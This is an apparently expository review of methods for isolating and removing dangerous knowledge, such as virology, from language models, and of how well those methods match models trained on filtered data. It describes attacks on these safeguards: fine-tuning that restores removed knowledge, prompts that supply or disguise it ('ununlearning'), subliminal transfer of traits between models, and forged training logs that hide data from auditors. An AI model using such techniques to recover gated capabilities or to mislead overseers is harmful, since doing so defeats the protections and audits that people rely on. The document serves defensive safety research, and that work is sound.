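Suppose that for virology A = 10, α = 0.1 and s₀ = 0, and that the baseline trains for 20,000 steps, ending with a loss of 3.71. If an ablated model has a loss of 4.00, the baseline reached that loss after (10/4)¹⁰ ≈ 9,500 steps, so the ratio is 0.48. A loss of 3.80 would give a ratio of 0.80. The ratio is thus very sensitive to average loss. On this curve, a loss 2 per cent above the baseline's lowers the ratio from 1 to about 0.8. A model that predicts the text better than the baseline has a ratio above 1.

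The gated model's target is the ratio of a filtered model, which is well above zero because a filtered model still learns ordinary English and general science from the core data. A ratio of 0.48 therefore doesn't mean that the model knows 48 per cent of virology.

### Children's stories

The most complete comparison uses the 26-million-parameter models trained on Simple Stories, with 44 core topics and four gated ones. As references, Roland and colleagues trained one filtered model on the core topics alone and four more that each added one gated topic. They also tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method that takes a model trained on everything and trains it to spread its predictions evenly over all possible words when it reads gated text. They trained every method with three random seeds and averaged the results over the five configurations:

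| Method | Core topics | Gated topics, kept | Gated topics, removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM is within about 0.02 of filtering on every measure. A little fine-tuning reverses almost all of MaxEnt's removal, which suggests that MaxEnt had mostly hidden the knowledge. The models' writing is consistent with the scores. When a story opened with a boy hearing a strange whirring outside his home, the baseline continued with an alien spaceship, while the filtered model and the ablated GRAM model both wrote about robots.

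The adapters' base model never trained on gated stories, yet it is further from the filtered models than GRAM is. This is because Roland and colleagues gave every single-run method the same total computation, so the base model trained on only part of the core data before adapter training began. A difference from the filtered models can therefore come from the length of training rather than from the gated data.

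The opposite mistake, missing leakage that is present, is also possible. A weaker core predicts all stories a little worse, including gated ones, while leakage makes it predict gated ones better, so the two effects can offset each other. GRAM's core is slightly weaker than the filtered models' (0.94 against 0.96), which could hide some leakage in the score for removed topics.

Averaging also hides differences between topics. In the configuration that kept stories about aliens, the ratio for stories with a deadline was 0.65 with filtering and 0.61 with GRAM, about three times the average gap.

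### Dual-use subjects and larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison with 800-million-parameter models and real data on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. They included general scientific papers in the core data and processed them like the gated papers, so that a model without virology would not score badly just because it had never seen a paper's format. They again trained five filtered models for each of three seeds. GRAM and the adapters both came close to the filtered models on core text and on subjects that were kept or removed. On virology, GRAM had a ratio of about 0.98 with its virology module on, and the virology adapter had a ratio of about 0.95.

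To try to recover the removed subjects, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 512 sequences per subject, about 1.3 per cent of the text on that subject in the training data. They allowed up to 200 passes and kept the best result. GRAM, the adapters and the filtered models resisted recovery about equally well, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect.

GRAM did better than the adapters when several subjects were on at once. Its virology score stayed the same with all four modules active, whereas adding all four adapters made predictions worse on every subject. But each filtered model was trained on at most one gated subject. Even with the baseline as the reference for having all four modules on, 10 of the 16 possible configurations have no retrained model to compare against.

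Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the data in proportion. They compared each GRAM model with one trained only on core text and virology, which left out cyber-security, nuclear physics and Lisp. GRAM and the adapters stayed close to filtering at every size, and for all three methods the ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. They suggest that small models mostly learn general language skills, which they can learn from any text, while large models also learn specialised content found only in the gated text.

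This trend is relative to a baseline that also improves with size. In absolute terms, larger models are still better at the removed subjects, as Roland and colleagues point out in their summary. The fine-tuning results have a similar limitation, since the attacker always got the same 512 sequences per subject. That was about 22 per cent as much text as the 50-million-parameter baseline had seen on each subject, but only 0.2 per cent as much as the 5-billion-parameter one. The larger models' improved resistance may be partly due to this relatively weaker attack.

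The match on subjects that were kept partly results from tuning. Below 5 billion parameters, Roland and colleagues sampled gated text more often to bring GRAM's modules up to the level of models trained on filtered data. At 5 billion, they changed how the software accumulated gradients but left the sampling rate unchanged, and GRAM's virology score rose above the trend. The match on removed subjects is better evidence, though there was only one run at each of the two largest sizes.

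### When half the labels are missing

In another experiment, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from a random half of the data for a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and the adapters treated the unlabelled text as core data, while GRAM trained on it with every module active. With all modules turned off after training, GRAM's ratio on gated subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for each of the other two methods. Its ratio on core text was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering.

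This is strong evidence for absorption, but retrain equivalence requires comparison with a model filtered using perfect labels, and this filter missed half the gated text. Roland and colleagues also trained a perfectly filtered model, and its ratio on core text was only 0.92. They attribute the other models' higher scores to skills transferred from gated text. If so, the gated text visibly changed GRAM's core, in this case for the better.

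The labels were also missing at random, so every kind of gated text still had some labelled examples. A real classifier is more likely to miss one kind consistently, such as virology discussed in informal language, and the module might then have no similar examples to learn from. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

### Leakage and relearning in SGTM

Shilov and colleagues measured leakage in SGTM by first training ordinary models on all the English children's stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. From the resulting loss curve, they found how many Spanish tokens would give an ordinary model the same loss as each ablated model. Leakage is that number divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM training data. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from any Spanish the filter misses. For the largest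 SGTM model, with 64 million parameters, leakage was between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled.

These leakage estimates may be too low. When measuring leakage, Shilov and colleagues skipped the adjustment to word probabilities that they made in their other tests. Any damage from ablation itself would therefore raise the loss and lower the equivalent number of tokens, which would look like better isolation.

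In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, the ablated SGTM model differed clearly from a filtered model, which was trained without the articles labelled as biology that SGTM gated. The researchers converted each model's loss into the computation that an ordinary model would need to reach it. On medicine, chemistry and earth science, the filtered model's loss was equivalent to losing 7 per cent of the training computation, while the ablated SGTM model's was equivalent to losing 38 per cent. On biology, the figures were 95 and 99 per cent. The ablated model therefore has less knowledge than the filtered one, which may suit someone worried about misuse but means that SGTM did not achieve retrain equivalence.

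The gated model is a closer match in how much data it needs to relearn the removed knowledge. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered baseline. The ablated SGTM model needed 92 million biology tokens. A model trained with biology articles filtered out needed 85 million, and one with medicine, chemistry and earth science articles also filtered out needed 92 million. RMU is an unlearning method that pushes a finished model's internal activations on gated text in a random direction. A model treated with it needed only 13 million.

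The whole training set contained about 137 million biology tokens, so SGTM's 92 million amounts to learning much of the subject again. But that total can obscure a difference early in fine-tuning. Shilov and colleagues also fine-tuned filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match SGTM's general performance. SGTM's loss on biology fell faster at first than that of the model trained with only biology filtered out, and then the two curves converged. They think SGTM may have removed some of the biology only superficially. An attacker who wants one protocol would care more about that early stage than about how many tokens it takes to relearn the whole subject.

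### Removing one article or seven novels

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether a NULLs model that stops using one source's sinks matches a model trained without that source. They ran the test on Wikipedia with a billion-parameter model, using fill-in-the-blank questions about facts from the removed articles. They scored each answer by its truth ratio, which is the probability of the right answer divided by the average probability of several plausible wrong ones, with an adjustment for length. They counted the model as knowing a fact if the ratio was above 1.

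Switching off one article's sinks hardly changed the score for facts that appear in several articles. Among facts found in only one article, those that the retrained model missed also mostly disappeared from the ablated model, and those that it could infer from other articles mostly remained. Two standard unlearning methods, by contrast, damaged knowledge from related articles about as fast as they removed the target.

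Random choices in the single retraining run can determine whether a borderline fact is sorted as missed or inferred. The retrained model's average score is therefore slightly lower on the facts it missed, and slightly higher on those it inferred, than a second retrained model's would be on the same lists. Even a perfect method would show a small gap, and estimating its expected size would require more retrained models.

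In a second comparison, Ghosal and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on the seven Harry Potter books and a large sample of web text, treating all the books as a single source, and another on the web text alone. With the Harry Potter sinks off, the first model matched the second in its loss on the books and its answers to 200 questions. An automated search for short prompts that would make the models reproduce passages also gave similar results for both. When the researchers fine-tuned both models on part of the books, the models' losses on the rest fell at nearly the same rate. Ten steps of the same fine-tuning were enough to undo a standard unlearning method.

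The gap between the ablated and retrained models grew as sources shared more sinks, but it stayed small. Ghosal and colleagues tested this on a quarter of Wikipedia by keeping the number of sinks per article fixed and shrinking the pool they came from. Giving each article more sinks at the same rate of overlap made the model remember much more with the sinks on, but had no consistent effect with them off.

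### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

The methods so far all control training from the beginning, but Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, start from mixture-of-experts models that others have already trained on both hazardous and general text. Their method, REX, adds eight new experts to each layer, copied from the experts used most for hazardous text relative to general text. In further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, general text updates only the old ones, and the router learns to separate the two kinds of text. Finally, they delete the new experts and use RMU to target the hazardous knowledge that remains.

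They tested REX on three models with 26 billion parameters or more, using WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, on which guessing scores 25 per cent. The fine-tuning in the last two rows used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, without the life-science portions:

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
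| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The cleaned model after fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the new experts put back, then deletion | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

The new experts hold some of the knowledge, since the score barely changed when Jin and colleagues instead deleted the same number of randomly chosen old experts from Intern-S2. But most of the knowledge remained elsewhere in the model. RMU lowered the scores, but fine-tuning without any life-science text returned two of the three models to their pre-RMU scores. Fine-tuning with the new experts attached worked better, but someone who downloads the cleaned model wouldn't have those experts.

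These results arise because hazardous text had already updated every part of these models during pretraining, including the attention layers and embeddings, which REX leaves frozen while it moves knowledge into the new experts. REX therefore has to remove hazardous knowledge from the core, whereas GRAM and SGTM limit how much enters it. Jin and colleagues compare REX with the original models and nine unlearning methods, using only one random seed. They don't compare it with versions trained on filtered data, which would require repeating the original developers' pretraining, so whether REX matches a model trained without the data remains untested.

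### An impossibility result and its limits

Some methods of removing data after training may be mathematically unable to achieve retrain equivalence. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies "local" unlearning, which uses only gradients on the data to be removed. The paper considers two linear models with more parameters than examples, trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders. The two models end up slightly different, and gradient ascent on the removed data makes the difference grow exponentially.

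A model with one weight w shows why. Suppose the data to be removed are a single example with input 1 and answer y. With squared error and a step size of 0.05, each step of gradient ascent is

w → w + 0.1 × (w − y).

If two models start 0.01 apart and every step multiplies the gap by 1.1, they are 1.17 apart after 50 steps, so they can't both be close to the same retrained model. An algorithm that isn't given the order of training can't correct for this.

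Yu and colleagues found similar behaviour in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets, putting the refusal examples first, second, third or last, and then tried to unlearn the refusals. In the smallest Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of a refusal by 7.9 if the refusals had come first and by 0.2 if they had come last. In two of the larger models, the effect on accuracy in school mathematics differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order.

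The theorem does not apply to deleting a module. Yu and colleagues exclude methods that prepare for removal during training and methods that use the remaining data. Deletion takes no gradient steps, so it doesn't amplify small differences. A frozen core with adapters achieves exact retrain equivalence despite being trained in stages, because the developer kept the gated data until last. The theorem would be relevant if a developer deleted a module and then tried to remove the remaining leakage by gradient ascent on gated text.

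The experiments indicate that the order of training matters for modular models. If a developer trains a GRAM model to follow instructions with its virology module on, the filtered reference model needs the same instruction training. Roland and colleagues do not yet know whether this training would preserve the separation between core and modules.

### From a close match to equivalence

Average loss can miss a short piece of dangerous knowledge. Suppose a test set of a million virology tokens contains one dangerous protocol of 50 tokens, and an ablated model has memorised it, so its loss on those tokens is 0 instead of 4. This lowers the average loss by only 0.0002. On the example curve for virology, the compute ratio also rises by only about 0.0002, while the reported error for GRAM's removed story topics was 0.017. The ablated model would therefore have practically the same score as a filtered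 model, even though only the ablated model could reproduce the protocol when asked.

Failing to find a difference is also weak evidence that there is none. With few, noisy runs, almost any two methods have overlapping error bars. None of these studies specifies in advance the largest difference that would still count as equivalent, so readers have to decide for themselves whether 0.77 is close enough to 0.78.

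Retraining with different seeds also produces a range of models. Yu and colleagues define retrain equivalence as an average squared distance of no more than a tolerance ε between the predictions of an unlearned model and a retrained one. If ε is smaller than the usual distance between two filtered models, one filtered model would fail the test against another. Measuring that distance takes many runs. One run gives no estimate of how much models vary, and three give a very rough one. If the variation is roughly normal, a 95 per cent interval for its standard deviation from three runs extends from about half the estimate to six times it.

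### A test with a margin set in advance

Equivalence testing starts from the assumption that two things differ by more than a chosen margin and requires evidence to reject it. Drug regulators use this approach for generic medicines, whose makers must show that the drug reaches the blood in nearly the same amount as the original. For a modular model, a test could work like this:

1. **Define the reference.** State the filtered model's core data, its stages of training and what replaces the gated batches. Otherwise a shorter run can look like removal, as it did with the adapters.
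2. **Choose the measures and margins before training.** Include average loss, but also particular facts found only in the gated data, and the results of fine-tuning. Each margin should reflect how much extra ability would be dangerous.
3. **Train several models of each kind with new random seeds.** The number of runs is what counts. Asking one model a thousand more questions reveals little about how the next one would turn out.
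4. **Compute a 90 per cent confidence interval for each difference.** Accept equivalence only if every interval lies entirely within its margin. If the statistical assumptions hold, a model outside any margin then has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing.

The team should also train some filtered models with a small, known amount of gated text mixed in. If the measures can't detect that text, passing the test means little. Shilov and colleagues already trained such models to draw their leakage curve.

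The story models can be used for a rough equivalence test. On removed topics, GRAM's ratio was 0.014 lower than filtering's before rounding. If the reported errors are 90 per cent intervals and the runs vary normally, the interval for the difference is about −0.030 to +0.002. GRAM would pass with a margin of 0.05 but not with 0.02. Someone worried only about misuse might require only that the ablated model be no more than 0.02 better than a filtered one, which GRAM would satisfy. This is fairly good evidence about average loss in small models, although anyone who picks a margin now has already seen the results. The runs at 2 and 5 billion parameters can't be tested this way because they give no interval.

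Comparing the two kinds of model on an individual fact takes many more models. In the Orrin virus example, filtered models worked out the right temperature, 41 °C, in 60 per cent of cases. Even if ablated models did so at exactly the same rate, a team would need about 410 models of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of confirming that the rates are within 10 percentage points of each other. Training that many might be affordable at 26 million parameters but not at 5 billion, so a developer would have to rely on results from small models to support a claim about a large one.

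## Why missing data does not guarantee missing capability

Suppose a developer avoids the need for such tests by freezing the core before the first gated batch. The virology texts then had no effect on the core. It still doesn't follow that nobody can get virology out of the model. That conclusion needs four more premises:

1. The developer labelled every document that contains the dangerous knowledge as gated.
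2. The model cannot work the knowledge out from the core data.
3. No later training brings the knowledge back.
4. Users cannot supply the knowledge themselves, in a prompt or through a tool.

If all four conditions hold, the model has no source for the knowledge and could answer correctly only by a lucky guess. If any one fails, the model may be able to do the gated task even though it is exactly data independent.

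### Text that the labels miss

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, so developers label them with software. Shilov and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a biology classifier that has 98 per cent recall and 44 per cent precision. It flags 98 per cent of the documents it should, but more than half of the documents it flags are harmless.

If a classifier with 98% recall had sorted GRAM's 40 million tokens of virology, and had missed tokens at the same rate as documents, 800,000 tokens would have ended up in the core data. Roland and colleagues used only about half a million tokens per subject in their simulated fine-tuning attack. Such a classifier could therefore leave more virology in the core data than the attacker had, so a developer with labels of this quality cannot claim that the core was never trained on any.

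The comparison does not show that the core would learn as much from the missed text as the attacker's model learned from its sample. The attacker could go through the same small sample up to 200 times, while the core would see the missed text only once, as one token in 20,000 of its data. Half a million tokens is also not a threshold at which the ability returns, since the ablated and filtered models resisted that attack fairly well. Shilov and colleagues' experiment with bilingual stories is more direct evidence of the risk, because a filtered model's Spanish improved quickly when the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish text.

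The 98 per cent figure in *Deep Ignorance* describes a list of 6,178 keywords, such as "viral assembly" and "filoviruses", not a trained classifier. The filter removes any document that contains at least two of these keywords. The researchers tested the list on scientific papers, on a language model's rewrites of those papers as lectures, exams and articles, and on ordinary web pages. But they picked the web pages from those the list had already flagged, so it could hardly miss any of them. The figure therefore shows how well the list catches papers and their rewrites, but not how much it misses on the web.

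The list passed about 375 million web documents without further checks. If one in 10,000 of them contained something relevant, that would be 37,500 documents, more than the 24,453 papers that the same researchers later used to attack their models.

Labels for whole documents also cannot single out a dangerous passage in an otherwise harmless text. The essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* proposes giving each training document a record of its dangerous lines, their category and the reason for concern, though someone would still have to find those lines. The essay also argues that a capable enough model will learn dangerous facts from mislabelled text whenever those facts help it predict the rest of the text, and it gives absorption as one reason to prefer gradient routing to filtering. One commenter replied that routing with partial labels still seemed well behind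 the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, judging by the experiment that routed only 20 word fragments.

Even accurate labels depend on how the developer defines the categories. Roland and colleagues took their virology data from a repository of biomedical papers and much of their core data from educational web pages, so a web page about how influenza enters a cell was probably core data for both GRAM and the filtered models. Bogen and colleagues describe a similar case in image generation. The developers of CommonCanvas trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, which excluded Disney's own pictures of Mickey Mouse. The model can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because people had photographed the character and released their photographs under those licences.

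### Knowledge that the core data imply

In the invented example of the Orrin virus, two harmless papers together implied a gated fact. Ghosal and colleagues use the term "inferred facts" for Wikipedia facts that appeared only in a removed article but that their retrained model still got right.

"Inferred" may be too strong a word for some of these facts, since the right answer only had to be more probable than the average wrong one. A model that has learned that a painter was French can assign a higher probability to Lyon than to Osaka as the birthplace without having learned anything else about the painter. Ghosal and colleagues also used an automatic comparison to decide which facts appeared only once, and it may have missed some repeats that were worded differently in another article. The difference between inferring and guessing matters less for misuse, since an attacker could also benefit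 from a good guess that narrows down the options.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) presents a cleaner test of whether a model can assemble a fact that no document contains. The researchers gave five large cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from a known city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the distances included random errors, so no single example was enough to identify the city. The researchers then asked the model which city City 50337 was, which country it was in, or what people eat there. GPT-3.5 did better than a baseline for lucky guesses, although the prompt contained no distances and the model did no step-by-step reasoning.

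This ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated structures. The task was also easier than working out a laboratory method that no document describes. GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to connect a new name to it, but a model would have to put the method together from its parts. In other respects the test understates the problem. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them, and real users can let a model reason at length before it answers, which makes it easier to combine facts.

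*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) summarises later experiments that found related abilities. In some, models could describe behaviour they had learned in training, although no training text described it. In others, models learned more from sources that the rest of the training data had shown to be reliable. The paper itself studies how models use facts from earlier training to make sense of later examples. A fact from pretraining and an example from fine-tuning, each harmless alone, might therefore together reveal something the developer meant to gate.

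To block a deduction, a developer has to gate at least one premise on every route to the conclusion. The Orrin example has only one route, and gating either of the two core papers would close it. But one of them is a general paper on protein K, which doctors may need for reasons unrelated to the virus. A real fact may have dozens of routes, and nobody has a list of them. Shumailov and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell what a model can infer from a given set of harmless facts.

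Bogen and colleagues argue that someone who has mastered the whole school chemistry curriculum can derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, but that a developer who gated all of it to prevent this would ruin the model for students. They accept that a few items, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, are dangerous enough in themselves to remove. Most dangerous knowledge is harder to separate from harmless knowledge. Anthropic concedes that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method, including data filtering, can separate them cleanly.

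### What later training can put back

Developers turn a pretrained model into a usable assistant by training it further on instructions, sample conversations and human feedback, which is called post-training. NULLs, like GRAM, has not been through this stage. In the proof for the frozen core, every later update to the core is another application of the rule U, so post-training data must meet the same conditions as core data. If experts wrote a thousand good answers to virology questions for the instruction data, those answers would teach virology to the core regardless of what the developer did in pretraining.

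Ordinary later training does not seem to restore missing knowledge by itself. In *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia text unrelated to dangerous biology, and the models' scores on dangerous biology did not change. The same fine-tuning quickly weakened the protection of a model that had seen all the data and then gone through circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful text. The researchers also trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after removing those that contained the blocked keywords. Both models gained about 2 percentage points on dangerous biology, which suggests that they had become a little better at multiple-choice tests.

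In another *Deep Ignorance* experiment, the researchers had a language model rewrite the dangerous papers with false information, hoping that training on them would make the filtered models even less capable. Instead, fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit patterns in the questions. A higher score after later training is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge has returned.

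Text written by other models is a less visible risk. Suppose a developer turns on a GRAM model's virology module and uses the model to write training conversations for the version without the module. A filter can look for any virology in the conversations. But a model can also pass on information through text that seems unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning, which Cloud and others reported in 2025.

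*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on those numbers. The number sequences contain no references to cats, yet the student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

Researchers have seen this in several OpenAI models and in two small open-weight ones. The student in this example picks up a simple preference, which takes very little information to specify. A laboratory protocol takes far more, and the experiment does not show that a student could learn one from number sequences. In the original study, the effect also depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. That condition does not rule out the effect in GRAM, because its versions with and without a module share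 a core. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, the low-rank adapters that many people use to fine-tune models with fewer computing resources. If that is right, a developer who updates all the parameters in post-training may have less to worry about.

Training the core on any text that the virology module helped to produce breaks data independence, whatever the text is about, because that text depends on the gated data. The developer can avoid this by using the ablated model to write the text.

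### Documents, search and tools

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, because language models are built to use whatever is in the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues call the return of removed knowledge through the prompt "ununlearning". In simplified notation, let M be the original model, M′ the model after removal and x a question about the removed subject. Their claim is that a user can often find some text p for which

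M′(p + x) ≈ M(x).

Shumailov and colleagues give a more dangerous version of their tiger example, in which a developer removes every use of the word "bomb" from the training data. A user then describes a substance with the properties of an explosive, gives it another name, and asks how to make it. If the model still has enough knowledge of chemistry and can reason, it can work out a recipe. They conclude that developers will also have to filter prompts and answers, and they expect those filters to be imperfect too.

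*Deep Ignorance* tests a simpler case, in which the prompt contains the answer. The researchers took 1,000 abstracts of dual-use biology papers and had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each, meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well. Filtered models with circuit breaking added did much worse, which suggests that filtering and circuit breaking protect against different things. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on dangerous biology and also supplied the abstracts, every defence failed.

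This test measures reading comprehension. It doesn't show that a filtered model could turn several papers into a working procedure or notice what is missing from them. The researchers add that a model with a search tool probably gives an attacker little extra help, since the attacker could use the search tool directly.

Bogen and colleagues describe a user whom that reply overlooks, one who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule but does not understand parts of it. The model explains those parts. Or the user lacks one detail, perhaps a single harmless-looking reaction, and the model fills it in. In both cases the danger comes from combining the user's documents with the model's general skill, which gating leaves in place. How much the model contributes depends on how hard the documents are to understand, and a better general model can explain harder ones.

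With the virology module off, an attacker still has to find the right document and judge whether it is reliable, whereas asking the model a question may be enough when the module is on. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a company that keeps its model on its own servers can also use retrieval to control access, by connecting a database of dual-use papers only for users it trusts.

### A guarantee relative to the filtered model

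Bogen and colleagues conclude that policymakers should not expect a model that can do "everything but X". They write that a toaster cannot design a bioweapon, but it can do little besides make toast. A computer or a language model is useful because people can adapt it to tasks its makers never planned, and nobody can rule out one such task without giving up much of that flexibility. Retraining has the same problem, because someone has to decide what to leave out. If they leave out too little, the model can still produce what the developer wanted to prevent, and if they leave out too much, it loses harmless knowledge as well.

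This objection is right if the claim is that the gated model is incapable. No proof about a training procedure can show that a library of ordinary biology papers implies nothing dangerous, or that a user will not paste in a document. The objection has much less force against a guarantee that only compares the gated model with a model trained on filtered data. Like a certificate of unlearning, such a guarantee covers every attack, because if the two models have exactly the same distribution, any attack is equally likely to succeed on both.

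This result holds even if all four premises fail. Both models trained on the same core data, so any mislabelled documents in it and any facts it implies reach both. Whatever the user supplies is part of the attack. Later training has the same effect on both models if the developer uses the same data and procedure for each and neither involves the gated data.

A company that wants to offer virology to vaccine laboratories could train its public model without any virology and train a second model for the laboratories. If it trains one modular model instead, the public would want to know whether the shared training run has made the public version more dangerous. Retrain equivalence means that the public version is no more dangerous than a model trained without virology. It does not show that this filtered model would be safe to release, and Bogen and colleagues' objections apply to the filtered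 model in full.

Only measurement can show whether a model lacks a capability after its training data has been filtered, and *Deep Ignorance* shows that the results can be hard to interpret. It tested models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens. On the WMDP biology questions, the most heavily filtered model scored 40 per cent and the unfiltered one 53, while guessing gives 25. But always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, so the researchers removed the 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the rest, the filtered model scored 35 per cent and the unfiltered one 43. When the models had to judge each answer separately, the filtered model fell to 24 per cent, no better than guessing, while the unfiltered one scored 36. The filtered model may have had no relevant knowledge and been good at multiple choice, or it may have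 had partial knowledge that helped only when it could compare the options.

Results from one filtered model are also weak evidence about a larger one. Roland and colleagues caution that the larger model can be better at a removed subject despite a lower compute ratio. Suppose a small model trained on all the data ends with a loss of 3.50 on virology, a large one ends with 2.50, and both follow the example curve with α = 0.1. With a compute ratio of 0.6, the small filtered model has a loss of 3.50 × 0.6^(−0.1) ≈ 3.68. With a ratio of only 0.3, the large filtered model has a loss of 2.50 × 0.3^(−0.1) ≈ 2.82. Removal looks twice as effective in the large model, yet that model predicts virology much better than even the small unfiltered model.

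A filtered model that is harmless at 5 billion parameters may not be harmless at a hundred times the size, because the larger model learns more from the same harmless biology, combines what it has learned better, and can make more use of a paper in the prompt. For a frozen core, the proof covers the comparison with a filtered model at any size. For GRAM, the comparison rests on experiments with average loss and limited fine-tuning. In either case, a developer can at most defend the claim that the gated model is no more capable than a filtered model, and someone still has to measure what the filtered model can do.

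## Checking the training process

The proof for the frozen core covers a specific training procedure, and the company may have departed from it, either through a bug or on purpose. Data independence is a claim about how training produced the weights, so examining the finished weights alone cannot show whether it holds.

### Identical weights from different data

Suppose a model has a single weight w, predicts w for every input, and trains on half the squared error. The gradient for a batch is then w minus the batch's average answer, so a batch with answers 2 and 6 produces the same step as one with answers 3 and 5. If the 6 came from a virology paper, the developer can train on the first batch and show an auditor a log that contains the second, and every number the auditor recomputes will match the log.

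Thudi and colleagues consider a training log that records checkpoints and the batches used between them, so that an auditor can repeat any step. Researchers had proposed such logs to prove who owns a model, since a thief with only the finished weights would struggle to invent one. But a developer who wants to hide some data already has the true log, and only has to replace the batches that contain that data with others that produce nearly the same update. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and they tested it on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They drew random batches that left out a chosen example and kept the one whose step came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000, the forged step gave parameters within about 10⁻⁶ of the true ones. They conclude that even a complete log cannot prove that data was absent.

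They also prove that forging becomes easier as batches grow, because the average gradients of large batches resemble one another. They assume that the original and replacement data come from the same distribution, so the proof doesn't cover a developer who must replace virology papers with text on other subjects. The average gradient of that text may be quite different.

Later work suggests that forging is difficult in practice. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, compared the errors in forged steps with the differences that arise when someone honestly repeats a step. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the forged errors were at least 10,000 times as large in 32-bit arithmetic, and about 100 times as large in bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format. But when the forger had to replace only one example in a batch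 of 100, some forged steps in bfloat16 were as accurate as honest ones. An auditor would therefore probably notice if whole virology batches had updated a core, but would probably miss one virology paper in a core batch of several hundred texts.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove in *The Measure of Deception* that, for several kinds of model, only a vanishingly small share of all possible data points have gradients that nearly match a given one. They infer that forged data would look unusual enough for statistical tests to catch. However, a forger searches for matches instead of drawing points at random, and the proof treats data as continuous numbers, while text is made of discrete tokens. Baluta describes, in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, a test for whether any two training samples would give the same update at a particular step. If no two would, an exact log identifies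 the data.

A guarantee about the training process is worth checking even for someone worried only about misuse, because tests of what a model knows cover only the attacks that someone tried. Examiners can run those tests even when they cannot test the model's training history. That history does not itself affect misuse, because an attacker would get the same help from two models with identical weights, even if only one was trained on virology papers.

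### Swapping the gated text

One direct test of data independence, based on its definition, is to train twice with the same seeds, core data and settings but different gated text, then compare the two cores bit by bit. This data-swap test applies the comparison in Tiwari and colleagues' definition of non-interference to the core's parameters instead of the model's outputs.

For example, suppose a model has a core parameter a and a module parameter b, both starting at 0. It predicts a for core text, with the module off, and a + b for gated text. The gradient is the prediction minus the right answer. For each parameter, the optimiser keeps a memory m of past gradients. At each step it halves m, adds the new gradient, and subtracts the new m from the parameter.

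Training consists of a core batch, a gated batch and another core batch. The right answer for core text is always 1. For gated text it is 2 in the first run, which uses a virology paper, and 0 in the second, which uses a pudding recipe.

The first core batch has a gradient of 0 − 1 = −1, which makes m = −1 and a = 1. With strict masking, the gated batch then changes only the module, so b becomes 1 in the first run and −1 in the second. On the last batch, the core's gradient is 0, so m halves to −0.5 and a rises to 1.5 in both runs.

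Now suppose the programmer blocks the core's step on gated batches but lets the optimiser add the gated gradient to the core's memory first. This gives the following values of a and m:

| After | Strict masking, either text | Leaking optimiser, virology paper | Leaking optimiser, pudding recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First core batch | a = 1, m = −1 | a = 1, m = −1 | a = 1, m = −1 |
| Gated batch | a = 1, m = −1 | a = 1, m = −1.5 | a = 1, m = 0.5 |
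| Second core batch | a = 1.5, m = −0.5 | a = 1.75, m = −0.75 | a = 0.75, m = 0.25 |

The leaking runs end with different cores, so the code fails the test. But the value of a was still the same in both runs immediately after the gated batch. The test therefore has to either compare the optimiser's memory as well or continue for some core batches after the last gated one.

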